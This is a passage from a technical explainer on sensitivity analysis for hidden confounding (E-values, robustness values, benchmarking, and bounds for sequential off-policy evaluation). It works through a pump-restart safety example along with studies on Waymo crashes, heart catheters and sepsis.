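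Suppose 8% of the pumps left alone and 2% of the restarted ones had a cracked shaft, and exactly these pumps were going to fail whether or not they were restarted. Restarting would then have no effect, and cracks would be only 4 times as common among the pumps left alone. But this requires a cracked shaft to predict failure perfectly. A factor that predicts failure less well would have to be more unevenly distributed between the two groups to explain the same difference in failures, as the table shows.

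| Times as common among pumps left alone | Times by which it must multiply the failure risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | no finite number is enough |
| 5 | 16 |
| 7.46 | 7.46 |
| 16 | 5 |
| no limit | 4 |

The first row shows a Λ of 4 and the middle row shows the E-value. Both are points on the same boundary, so neither is more conservative than the other. People make a mistake when they compare an E-value from one study with a Λ from another.

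The usual E-value concerns only whether the action has any effect. An estimate can pass that test and still get the size of the effect wrong. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft. Among Windows users who chose to switch on a new feature, the best estimate was that the feature made a certain event 54% less likely, but an experiment put the reduction at 43%. The estimate had easily passed the standard check of whether a plausible hidden confounder could reduce the effect to zero. Young and Dillon recommend testing against other values too, such as the cost of the treatment.

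For the utility, the other value is its 3% threshold. Ding and VanderWeele's bias factor B also limits m, the failure rate the pumps left alone would have had after a restart, to 2% × B. The threshold judgement fails when m reaches 4%, so B has to be 2, which gives an E-value of 3.4.

VanderWeele and Ding also recommend reporting an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. The next table gives this E-value for both judgements, using one-sided 95% limits.

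| Judgement | Λ | Λ with sampling error | E-value | E-value with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action risk is below 3% | 2 | 1.58 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Action risk is no higher than baseline risk | 4 | 3.34 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

### The robustness value

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cornfield's approach works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios. For an outcome such as minutes out of service, analysts often use linear regression and report the *robustness value*, which Cinelli and Hazlett introduced in 2020. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents the robustness value and the E-value as the two common statistics for reporting how strong the confounder would have to be.

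The robustness value measures a hidden confounder by the share of variation it explains. Let R²ₐ be the share it explains of the variation in the action that is left after accounting for recorded features, and R²ᵧ the share it explains of the variation in the outcome that is left after accounting for the action and those features. The confounder can reduce the estimated effect to zero if

R²ᵧ × R²ₐ / (1 − R²ₐ) ≥ f²

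where f is the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom. The robustness value is the share at which this becomes an equality when both shares are the same:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the pump log, the difference of 6 percentage points has a t-statistic of 13.9 with 9,998 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.139 and the robustness value is 0.13. A confounder that explained 13% of the remaining variation in both restarts and failures would be just strong enough to reduce the difference to zero. One that explained 11% of both would be enough to make the difference statistically insignificant.

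This number is easy to misread when the harm is rare. The sound of the pump explains only about 1.6% of the variation in failures, well below 13%, but it more than reverses the result because it explains 64% of the variation in the operators' choices. An engineer who knew only the 1.6% figure might wrongly conclude that the sound was too weak to matter. The figure is low because about nine in ten pumps survive even when they sound wrong. Saying that such pumps fail 11 times as often gives a better idea of the danger.

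Two studies with the same robustness value can also deserve different degrees of trust. In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) construct two data sets of 1,000 cases with robustness values of 0.833 and 0.838. In both, a recorded feature is a rough proxy for the hidden confounder, but in the first it predicts the action much more closely. Dalal and colleagues prove that in a linear model, the bias left after adjusting for such a proxy grows with how strongly the proxy is associated with the action, relative to the variation in the action that remains. If the pump log contained a crude vibration reading, the utility should trust its estimate less the more closely operators had followed that reading.

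They apply this to smoking. In American survey data, smoking was much more strongly associated with poverty in 2015–16 than in 1971–74. A hidden effect of social position could therefore distort an estimate from the recent data more than one from the earlier data, even if both had the same robustness value.

### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reported in 2026 that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The claim covers 271.3 million miles driven up to the end of June. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

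The ratio of the two rates is 0.18. Its inverse is 5.56, which gives an E-value of 5.56 + √(5.56 × 4.56), or about 10.6. Ding and VanderWeele show that the method works for counts as well as yes-or-no outcomes. The rates correspond to about 182 Waymo crashes, and allowing for sampling error in that number lowers the E-value to about 9.

Time of day is one possible confounder. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. By Cornfield's inequality, time of day could explain the whole difference only if the most dangerous hours were at least 5.56 times as dangerous as the safest, and at least 5.56 times as common in human driving as in Waymo's. The second condition is very implausible for a taxi service.

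The E-value does not cover errors in counting crashes. Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while the human figures come from police reports. The federal road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, the reduction would be 74%, and the E-value would be about 7. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of under-reporting may not be accurate for the cities where it operates.

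Differences in which crashes get reported can also make automated cars look worse than they are. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 736 crashes on public roads in which automation was engaged and judged that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police-reported human crashes would have overstated the automated cars' crash rate more than fourfold.

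The E-value depends heavily on the human benchmark, as results for individual cities show. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, which give E-values of about 20 and 5. Waymo's own crash rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. If part of the gap between the human rates comes from how thoroughly each city records injuries, San Francisco's E-value is too high for a reason unrelated to confounding.

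Waymo's comparison has other limits. Its cars sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to be injured, although crashes that deployed an airbag, which don't depend on whether passengers are present, were also 82% less common. The comparison leaves out freeways. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for measuring how Waymo changes the present crash rate but not for deciding between a Waymo and a ride with a sober friend.

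Neither confounding nor under-reporting seems able to explain the whole difference, so the direction of Waymo's result looks reliable. The 82% figure is less certain because it depends on the correction for unreported crashes.

### Objections to the E-value

An analyst can calculate an E-value from the risk ratio alone. The E-value for the pump log is 7.5 whether the operators listened to the pumps or tossed coins, so it doesn't measure how strong the confounding was. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, report that critics think E-values can mislead for this reason.

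VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, concede that the E-value is only a transformation of the estimate. They reply that the same is often true of a p-value, and that few people can work out in their heads how much confounding would be needed to explain away a given risk ratio.

VanderWeele and Ding show why the conversion is useful with two studies of breastfeeding. In one, breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia (p < 0.001). In the other, mothers who breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer (p = 0.006). The leukaemia result is stronger evidence of an association, but its E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer, so a much weaker confounder could explain it.

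The E-value also does not account for how common the confounder is. With both ratios at 7.46, the confounder would have to be present in every pump left alone and in 13% of the restarted ones to explain away the pump comparison. If it were present in only 10% of the pumps left alone and 1.3% of the restarted ones, it would produce a risk ratio of 1.5, not 4. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the E-value is far too pessimistic when the confounder is known to be rare, and they advise against using it in that case.

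Ioannidis, Tan and Blum objected in 2019 that a high E-value may give false reassurance. Dozens of unknown confounders, if they exist, could have very large combined associations even if each is modest. Greenland worried about the opposite error, that a low E-value may make a good study look weak. Adjusting for strong recorded factors such as age and sex may already have removed much of the bias from unrecorded ones.

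Sjölander and Greenland show that both can be right, using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They looked at whether patients who had taken certain anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. They assumed that the 14 possible confounders in the records were the only ones, so they could hide some of them and compare the resulting bias with the bias that the formula allows.

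With all 14 confounders hidden, the risk ratio was 1.24 instead of the correct 1.15, an error of about 7%. The E-value was 1.79, but the true values of the two ratios in the bias factor were far higher, at 9.93 and 261, and the formula allowed a true risk ratio as low as 0.13. The two ratios were so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of age, illness, occupation and other features. Those combinations caused little bias because few patients had them. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced the error to below 1%, but the formula did not rule out a protective effect until the adjustment included 11 of the 14.

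VanderWeele and colleagues had suggested getting round this problem by imagining a coarser version of the confounders, such as a few age bands instead of exact ages, that would still remove nearly all of the bias. The ratios for this version would be smaller. They also argued that if the unrecorded factors could plausibly raise the risk fivefold, researchers should probably look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland reply that the ratios for an imaginary coarsening are hard to guess, and that ratios above 5 can occur with very little bias, as in the Swedish records.

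The critics have the better evidence on this point, at least for studies with many hidden factors, but the two sides agree about the simpler case of a single confounder. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, say that the method helps most when researchers suspect one particular unrecorded confounder or have already adjusted for all the known ones. Sjölander and Greenland accept its use for a single known confounder. The utility may fit this simpler case if the audio line was the operators' only extra source of information.

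#### Automatic verdicts

An E-value takes seconds to calculate, and many authors have used it to dismiss confounding without thinking about it. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) covers 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Authors concluded in only 14 of these papers that confounding probably threatened any of their main results. Their judgments evidently had little to do with the size of the E-value, since the median was 1.82 where they thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely.

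Some papers replace the judgement with a fixed cut-off. *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, which links cannabis use to birth defects, states that E-values above 1.25 are usually taken to imply causality. A risk ratio of just 1.042 gives an E-value of 1.25, so under this rule almost any association would count as causal.

VanderWeele and Mathur reply that they never proposed cut-offs, because a large E-value in one field may be small in another. An E-value of 2 is more reassuring for deaths from all causes than for suicide, which has known risk factors with ratios of 5 or even 10. They also point out that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding. A crude calculation may be better than no discussion, but authors still have to explain why the confounding was weaker than the tipping point.

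They recommend that researchers report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, discuss which unrecorded factors might confound the result, and compare the E-value with the measured associations of similar factors. They suspect that researchers tend to leave out small E-values, so they want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study.

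### A safety statement for the pump log

The utility could report its threshold judgement as follows.

> The judgement is that fewer than 3% of the pumps would fail within a day if the agent restarted the controller in all 10,000 logged cases. Operators restarted 5,000 of the pumps, and 2.0% of those failed. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the judgement holds if, for every kind of pump that operators could tell apart, the odds of a restart differed from the average odds by a factor of less than 2. With a one-sided 95% allowance for sampling error, that factor falls to about 1.6. Operators could hear the pumps over an audio line that the utility did not record, and nobody has shown that the sound changed the odds by less than that factor. The calculation does not cover pumps that operators would never have restarted, failures missing from the log, differences between the agent's restarts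 and the operators', effects of one restart on other pumps, or future pumps unlike these.

An advocate of automatic restarts could use the same log to write something much more reassuring.

> Restarted pumps failed 75% less often than pumps left alone (p < 0.001). To explain this away, a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both restarts and failures by a factor of 7.5. Automatic restarts are therefore safe.

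Both figures in the second statement are correct, but they concern the comparison. The utility's decision also depends on the 3% threshold, for which the E-value is 3.4, or 2.5 after allowing for sampling error. Its second sentence is wrong because the two associations would not both have to reach 7.5. A factor that was 5 times as common among the pumps left alone and made failure 16 times as likely would also be enough. The last sentence is justified only if no such confounder exists, but the sound of the pumps was strong enough to be one.

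## Judging whether a confounder that strong is plausible

A hidden factor with a Λ of 2 could overturn the threshold judgement for the pump log, but the utility still has to decide whether such a factor is likely to exist. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (Hu and Westling, 2025) lists this as the last of four steps in a sensitivity analysis, after deriving the bounds, allowing for sampling error and finding the tipping point. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) calls it arguably the most difficult part of the analysis. Analysts often approach it by *benchmarking*, which uses the measured strength of recorded features as a guide to how strong a hidden factor could be.

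### Leaving out one feature at a time

The pump log has had no recorded features so far. Suppose the utility finds two in its maintenance records: whether the pump's latest vibration reading was normal or high, and whether a technician had serviced the pump in the past year. These two features divide the 10,000 proposals into four groups of 2,500.

| Recorded features | Restarted | Failed | Left alone | Failed |
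|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vibration, serviced | 1,750 | 24 | 750 | 51 |
| Normal vibration, not serviced | 1,500 | 24 | 1,000 | 75 |
| High vibration, serviced | 1,000 | 26 | 1,500 | 125 |
| High vibration, not serviced | 750 | 26 | 1,750 | 149 |

Including the features lowers both tipping points. Operators restarted only 30% of the pumps in the last row, so each failure among them represents more pumps. The highest action risk becomes 1% + 1.26% × Λ, which reaches the 3% threshold when Λ is 1.6 instead of 2. The comparison with the baseline holds up to a Λ of 3.3 instead of 4.

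To benchmark the vibration reading, the analyst acts as if the utility had never recorded it:

1. Estimate the odds of a restart using both features. In the first row, operators restarted 70% of the pumps, so the odds are 2.33.
2. Estimate them again without the vibration reading. Operators restarted 55% of all recently serviced pumps, so the odds are 1.22.
3. Divide one by the other, which gives 1.91. Do the same for the other rows, invert any ratio below 1, and keep the largest.
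4. Estimate the action risk without the feature, assuming no other confounding, to see how much leaving it out changes the result.

| Left out | Largest change in odds | Estimated action risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.26% |
| Service | 1.26 | 2.22% |
| Vibration | 1.91 | 2.02% |
| Both | 2.33 | 2.00% |

A hidden factor that influenced the operators as much as vibration did could overturn the threshold judgement, because 1.91 is above 1.6, but only if it also predicted failures very well, which vibration does not. Leaving out the vibration reading changes the estimated risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, while a hidden factor would have to change it by about three quarters of a point to bring it to 3%.

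The comparison looks safer. Overturning it would take a hidden factor with a Λ of 3.3, which is stronger than both recorded features together.

### The heart catheter data

In right heart catheterisation, doctors pass a thin tube through a vein into the heart to monitor a seriously ill patient. Connors and colleagues reported in 1996 that patients who had the procedure within a day of entering intensive care were less likely to survive. In 2026, Baitairian and colleagues reanalysed the records of 5,735 patients from five American hospitals. After they adjusted for 47 recorded features, survival at 30 days was still lower with the catheter, but the tipping point was a Λ of only about 1.2.

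They then left out each feature in turn, treating some categories, such as income bands, as separate features. Only nine features, including sex, age and immunosuppression, had a strength below 1.2. The median strength was 1.63. Mean blood pressure had a strength of 4.86, and a measure of how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen had one of 35.6.

Baitairian and colleagues conclude that a small confounder could explain the whole association. This is reasonable, because a doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient was could easily have changed the odds of catheterisation by a fifth. These records therefore can't establish harm unless someone can rule out fairly weak hidden confounding. The result doesn't show that the catheter is safe, or that such a confounder exists.

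### How a benchmark can mislead

For the pumps, the benchmark wrongly suggests that the comparison is robust. The comparison is false if the operators were listening to the pumps, and the sound influenced them far more than either recorded feature did. The calculation could not have revealed this, because people record what is easy to record, while the operators had reason to rely on whatever told them most about the pump.

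#### More recorded features can raise Λ

Λ can rise as the utility records more features, though an analyst might expect it to fall. Before the utility recorded any, the sound had a Λ of 9. Recording them raised Λ to 21 because some pumps with high vibration and no recent service nevertheless sounded normal. For such a pump, the true odds of a restart were still 9, but the nominal odds for its group were 0.43. Even so, recording the features moved the estimated risk slightly closer to the truth, from 2.00% to 2.26%.

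*Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2025) credits this paradox to the statistician James Robins. It affects benchmarking directly because leaving out a feature changes the set of features against which the analyst measures confounding strength. For the same reason, an analyst can't take a Λ from another study unless that study recorded the same features.

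#### The answer depends on how the analyst estimates the odds

Two analyses of the same breast cancer data show how much the estimation method can matter. Lee, Park and Lee studied 686 patients to test whether adding the drug tamoxifen to chemotherapy delayed recurrence. An expert expected any hidden confounding to be weaker than the influence of tumour size, which Lee and colleagues estimated at 1.17. Their tipping point at five years was higher, at 1.35, so the benefit seemed robust. Baitairian and colleagues estimated the influence of tumour size at 2.05, because they predicted each patient's odds with a model fitted to other patients. Their tipping point was 1.47, so the benefit no longer seemed robust. Allowing for sampling error lowered the tipping point to about 1.1, below even the first estimate of 1.17 for tumour size.

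#### A few cases can set the maximum

Λ has to cover every case, so a few unusual ones can determine the benchmark. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 pumps had a rare type of seal and operators restarted only one of them. The odds of these pumps being restarted were 1 to 19, so leaving out seal type would give a benchmark strength of about 19. Even if a restart broke all 20, they would account for only 0.2 percentage points of the action risk.

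Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by using the 95th percentile instead of the maximum. They studied 3,826 children who attended Head Start (a public preschool programme for poor families), another preschool or none. Family income had the highest 95th percentile, 3.6, and the child's sex had the lowest, 1.5. Jin and colleagues set Λ to 3.6.

Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies*, also use a model that limits how much the hidden factor changes the weights on average rather than in the worst case. They think worst-case bounds are often too conservative. A limit on the average is less suitable for a safety judgement when the few cases with extreme odds may also be the most dangerous.

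Their study compares 38 hospitals certified for excellent nursing with 368 others. Because the certification applies to whole hospitals, leaving out a feature of the hospital tends to cause more bias than leaving out a feature of the patient. For the same reason, if the utility had let only some control rooms restart pumps, vibration readings would be a poor benchmark for a hidden difference between the rooms.

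#### A recorded feature may be a poor measure of the hidden one

Benchmarking treats vibration as a separate factor whose influence the analyst has already removed. But vibration may be a rough measure of the same fault that the operators heard. Dalal and colleagues give a formula for the bias that remains in a linear model after adjusting for such a proxy:

bias = γ × s² × b / v

Here γ is the hidden factor's effect on the outcome, s² is the variance of the proxy's measurement error, b is the slope from regressing the action on the proxy, and v is the variance in the action that the proxy doesn't explain. The analyst can estimate b/v from the records, but not γ or s². The formula assumes that the proxy is related to the action only through the hidden factor.

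In their two constructed data sets with nearly equal robustness values, b/v was about 2.0 in one and 0.6 in the other. The estimated effect was too high by 1.08 in the first and by 0.32 in the second.

### Formal benchmarks

An informal benchmark can be wrong even when the hidden factor is exactly like the recorded one. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, demonstrate this with simulated data. A hidden factor Z is independent of a recorded feature X and influences both the action and the outcome as much as X does. The action has no effect on the outcome, but a regression that adjusts only for X estimates an effect of 0.5 because it omits Z.

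An analyst who knows that Z is just like X should therefore find that Z could explain the whole estimate. With the informal method, the analyst measures how much variation X explains and assumes that Z explains the same amount. X explains a third of the variation in the action, and a tenth of the variation in the outcome that remains after accounting for the action. A hidden factor with those shares would reduce the estimate only to about 0.31, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the effect is real.

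The first reason is that the two shares have different denominators. X explains a third of all the variation in the action, but Z explains half of the variation that X leaves unexplained. The second reason is that the action depends on both X and Z. Among cases with the same value of the action, a high X tends to go with a low Z, which makes X appear less strongly related to the outcome than it is.

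Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, replace the informal method with a formal bound. The analyst states how many times as strong as X the hidden factor could be, and the method converts this into the shares that the bias formula needs. If X explains a share R² of the variation in the action, a hidden factor k times as strong explains

k × R² / (1 − R²)

of the variation that X leaves. With k = 1 and R² = 1/3, this is one half, as it should be. A longer correction raises the share for the outcome from a tenth to a third. A hidden factor with these shares reduces the estimate to exactly zero, which is the right answer.

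The formal method corrects the arithmetic, but the analyst still has to justify k. *Benchmarking the Unobserved*, a study of such bounds, finds that if k is too low, the bound fails abruptly once the hidden factor becomes stronger than the benchmark. As the bound begins to fail, all the usual summary statistics look more reassuring.

Many methods also assume that the hidden factor is unrelated to the recorded ones, as Z was to X, but the sound of a pump is clearly related to its vibration. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, call this assumption strong and often implausible, and offer a way to compare hidden and recorded factors without it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) lets researchers benchmark separately how well the hidden factor explains the action and how well it explains the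 outcome. They can then avoid making an assumption about how closely the two influences are aligned.

#### Calibrated sensitivity models

In a *calibrated sensitivity model*, the analyst assumes from the start that hidden confounding is at most c times as strong as measured confounding, instead of choosing a Λ and comparing it with the recorded features afterwards. The tipping point is then a value of c.

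For the pumps, we could measure a factor's strength by how far its Λ exceeds 1, which gives vibration a strength of 0.91. The threshold judgement fails when c is about 0.65, so a hidden factor about two thirds as strong as vibration would be enough to overturn it. The comparison fails when c is about 2.5. On this scale, the sound was 22 times as strong as vibration.

This approach also handles sampling error better than the usual comparison, which treats the strength of vibration as exact even though it is an estimate. With a calibrated model, the analyst can resample the log and recompute both the bound and the strength of vibration each time to get a confidence interval that accounts for error in both. The result is easier to interpret than a Λ, but it still depends on the recorded features being a sensible basis for judging the hidden confounder.

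### Evidence from outside the benchmark

#### Outcomes that the action cannot affect

A *negative control outcome* is an outcome that the action cannot affect but that may share hidden causes with the harm. Suppose the utility also logs leaks from pump seals, and engineers are sure that restarting a controller doesn't affect them. If, among pumps with the same recorded features, 3% of those left alone leaked within a day compared with 1% of those restarted, the restart can't have caused the difference. The same use of Bayes' rule that bounded the missing failure rate then shows that Λ must be at least 3, ignoring sampling error.

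*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* applies similar logic to comparisons over time. It suggests assuming that confounding after the action is no stronger than the confounding seen in earlier periods. The utility could check whether the pumps that operators declined to restart had already been developing more faults the week before than the pumps they restarted.

A difference in leaks shows that hidden confounding is present. Equal leak rates are weaker evidence that it is absent, because the operators may have heard worn bearings, which make a pump fail, but not worn seals, which make it leak. To conclude that confounding is small, the utility would have to assume that every hidden factor that affects failures affects leaks about as much. The review of these methods by Baitairian and colleagues includes what they believe is the first working implementation of a method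 for estimating Λ from negative controls.

#### Reference bounds from an instrument

An instrument can supply a second set of bounds to compare with those from Λ. Jin and colleagues did this with an American study of job training, in which a lottery determined which of 9,223 applicants were eligible. About 23% did not follow their assignment, so people who took the training may have differed from the rest in motivation or health. Jin and colleagues applied Balke and Pearl's method to the lottery to bound the effect of training for each type of applicant. They then raised Λ until its worst case was at least as bad as the instrument's for 80% of applicants. This required a Λ of 2.5 for bounds on the gain from training and 4.5 for bounds on the earnings that would follow.

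These values do not measure hidden confounding, because wider bounds from the instrument lead to a larger Λ even if there is no confounding. The bounds here are wide partly because so many people ignored their assignment. The 80% target is also a choice. The resulting limits allow little training, since a rule based on the gain trains almost nobody once Λ reaches 1.5, and one based on earnings trains only about 4.6% of applicants when Λ is 2.5. Jin and colleagues call the choice of Λ an unresolved issue and recommend reporting results for a range of values.

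An instrument is more informative when it contradicts the assumption of no confounding, as the lenient and strict control rooms did. If the instrument is valid, the contradiction is evidence of confounding. Huang and McCartan (2026), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, show that hidden confounding magnifies the error from an invalid instrument. The instrument may therefore be least reliable as a reference when confounding is strong, which is when the utility most needs it.

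One example is a study of whether secret police surveillance in communist Poland provoked protests. Its instrument was the number of local priests who secretly worked for the police, because the Church was thought to assign priests to parishes at random. But the Church may have sent its most trustworthy priests to cities with a history of protest, and the collaborating priests may have influenced their parishioners directly. Either would make the instrument invalid.

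#### A lower limit from a small trial

A trial can rule out values of Λ that are too small. If the true Λ is no larger than some value, the bounds for that value should contain the trial's result, apart from sampling error. De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2024) turned this into a statistical test, which Baitairian and colleagues describe in their review. The analyst tests a series of values, and the smallest one that the test does not reject becomes a lower limit on Λ. For a drug already on sale, the trial that led to its approval may be enough for this test.

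Suppose the utility restarts 400 randomly chosen pumps and 24 (6%) fail. A one-sided 95% lower limit on the action risk is then about 4.1%. With both features recorded, the highest possible action risk is 1% + 1.26% × Λ, so Λ must be at least about 2.5 for the risk to reach 4.1%, ignoring sampling error in the log. The sound's actual Λ was 21. The minimum of 2.5 is much lower because we calculated it by assuming that the hidden factor distorts the result as much as its strength allows.

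A trial that agrees with the log doesn't show that Λ is small. The test would give a lower limit of 1, but Λ could still be much larger if operators responded strongly to something that has little to do with failure. A large trial could show that the bias in the estimated action risk is small, but it would also measure that risk directly, so the utility would hardly need Λ to judge it. The lower limit is more useful for other questions that the same log has to answer, such as the risk of a different harm that the trial did not record.

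#### Asking the people who chose

An analyst can also ask experts how much an unrecorded factor could have changed the odds of the action among otherwise similar cases. Few people can answer this directly, so the utility could describe to its operators ten pumps that look the same on their screen, of which they would normally restart five, and ask how many they would restart if all ten sounded wrong. If they say one, the odds of a restart fall from 1 to 1/9, which implies a Λ of 9. Baitairian and colleagues warn, however, that experts may be biased or have no useful opinion.

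Asking operators what influenced their decisions can show that confounding is present, and it costs much less than a trial. A reassuring answer is only as reliable as the operators' insight into their own decisions, and it doesn't cover factors that nobody thought to ask about.

Records of how the operators worked would be stronger evidence that confounding is small. Suppose the system shows that they opened the audio line for 50 of the pumps they left alone and for none of those they restarted. Suppose also that, apart from the audio, they had only the two recorded features to go on. The utility could then assume that a restart would have broken all 50, and treat the other pumps as unconfounded. Sampling error aside, the action risk would be at most about 2.8%, and the threshold judgement would hold.

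## Bounding risk over a sequence of actions

The pump log has one decision per pump, but agents usually make several in a row. Hidden confounding causes larger errors over a sequence because the errors from each decision multiply.

Suppose a pump's controller keeps malfunctioning until a technician arrives, so operators decide each day whether to restart it. Each day they restart the controllers of half the pumps still running, whatever happened before, and 2% of those pumps fail that day. The utility wants to know the risk that a pump would fail within five days if the agent restarted its controller every day.

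### Importance weights

Few pumps in the log received exactly the sequence of actions the agent would take. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records produced under one decision rule to estimate how a different rule would perform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that "off-policy" means only that the two rules differ. Treating the estimate as the effect of adopting the new rule requires further assumptions about why people acted as they did.

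The standard method extends inverse-propensity weighting to sequences. For each decision in a record, the analyst divides the probability that the new rule would have made the same choice by the probability that the operators made it, given everything recorded up to then. The product of these ratios is the record's *importance weight*:

estimated result = average of (outcome × ratio on day 1 × ratio on day 2 × …)

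If the new rule is to restart every day, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 on days with a restart and zero on days without one. Of 10,000 pumps, operators would have restarted about 282 on all five days without a failure. Each of these counts as 2⁵ = 32 pumps, for a total of about 9,040, so the estimated five-day risk is 9.6%.

Over ten days only about eight pumps would qualify, and each would count as 1,024, so one more or one fewer would move the estimate by about 10 percentage points. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which estimation became difficult beyond about ten decisions for this reason, even apart from confounding.

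The weights are correct only if unconfoundedness holds at every decision, given the history recorded up to then.

### Ten decisions that change nothing

Namkoong and colleagues show how badly the weights can fail, using an example in which the actions have no effect on the outcome. A hidden factor U is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest. The outcome is good when U is 1 and bad when U is 0. At each step, the decision-maker acts with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) if U is 1 and 1/(1 + √Γ) if U is 0.

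With Γ = 1.5, these probabilities are about 55% and 45%, so the hidden factor has only a small effect on any single decision. But the effect compounds over repeated decisions. A case with U = 1 is about 1.22 times as likely as one with U = 0 to receive the action at each step, and about 7.6 times as likely to receive it ten times in a row. About 88% of the cases that received it every time therefore had a good outcome.

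| Number of decisions | Apparent success rate of always acting | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 50% |

In the records, never acting appears to succeed only 12% of the time over ten decisions, 77 percentage points less than always acting, although the two policies actually succeed equally often. The apparent gap would be the same with unlimited data.

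We can also treat the choice between always acting and never acting as one decision. The odds of always acting rather than never acting are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as high when U is 1 as when U is 0. A Γ of 1.5 at each of ten steps can therefore distort this comparison as much as a Γ of 58 at a single decision. An engineer who considers 1.5 a cautious limit for one restart may not realise how much confounding it allows over ten.

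### When only one decision is confounded

To get useful bounds, Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden factor influenced only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives, doctors decide whether to give antibiotics, often without a full medical history. An unrecorded illness may affect both that decision and the patient's survival. Afterwards, they follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. The unrecorded illness can keep affecting the patient's health, as long as it doesn't influence the later treatment decisions.

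The analyst then applies a limit Γ to the antibiotics decision and ordinary importance weights to the rest. A naive worst-case bound multiplies every good result by 1/Γ and every bad one by Γ. This bound is valid but very loose, because it ignores the requirement that the corrected weights have the right average.

The one-day pump log shows how loose the naive bound can be. If a pump that survives scores +1 and one that fails scores −1, the restarted pumps average 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. With Γ = 2, the naive bound on the average if every pump were restarted is 0.98/2 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.45. That would mean a failure rate of about 28%, but the sharp limit under the same Γ is just under 3%.

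Namkoong and colleagues instead get the bound by fitting a prediction. Ordinary least squares finds the number with the smallest total squared error, which is the average. Their version multiplies the squared error by Γ when the actual result is worse than the prediction, which pulls the prediction towards the bad results. For the restarted pumps at Γ = 2, the best-fitting number is 0.92, which corresponds to a failure rate of 3.9%, the highest that Rosenbaum's limit allows for the pumps left alone.

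In a longer sequence, the calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply each result by the importance weights for the decisions after the confounded one.
2. For each action available at the confounded decision, fit the lopsided prediction to these weighted results, using the history recorded up to that point. This gives the worst average for cases that did not receive the action.
3. Combine it with the observed results of cases that did receive the action, and apply the weights for the decisions before the confounded one.

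The analyst fits one model for each action at the confounded decision, not one for each possible sequence of actions. Any standard prediction method can be used, including a neural network. But the estimated bound is guaranteed to approach the intended one in large samples only for models that are linear in their parameters and flexible enough to represent the right answer.

#### The sepsis simulation

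Namkoong and colleagues tested the bound on simulated sepsis patients, for whom they could compute the true results. The simulator tracks diabetes and four vital signs, and allows eight combinations of antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and mechanical ventilation. Each simulation lasts at most five steps and scores +1 for discharge and −1 for death. They compared two policies that differ only in whether the patient gets antibiotics at the start, and the policy that gives them has the better true result.

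The simulated doctors were more likely to give antibiotics to patients who would have done well anyway, so the ordinary estimate exaggerated the benefit. With a true Γ of 2, the fitted bounds still showed that antibiotics were better, but the naive bounds for the two policies overlapped.

With a true Γ of 5, the fitted bounds kept the two policies in the right order up to Γ = 5.6, while the naive bounds did so only up to 1.75. An analyst using the naive method would have dismissed a correct conclusion as fragile. But the margin between 5 and 5.6 is small, and someone working with real records wouldn't know the true value.

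#### The autism simulation

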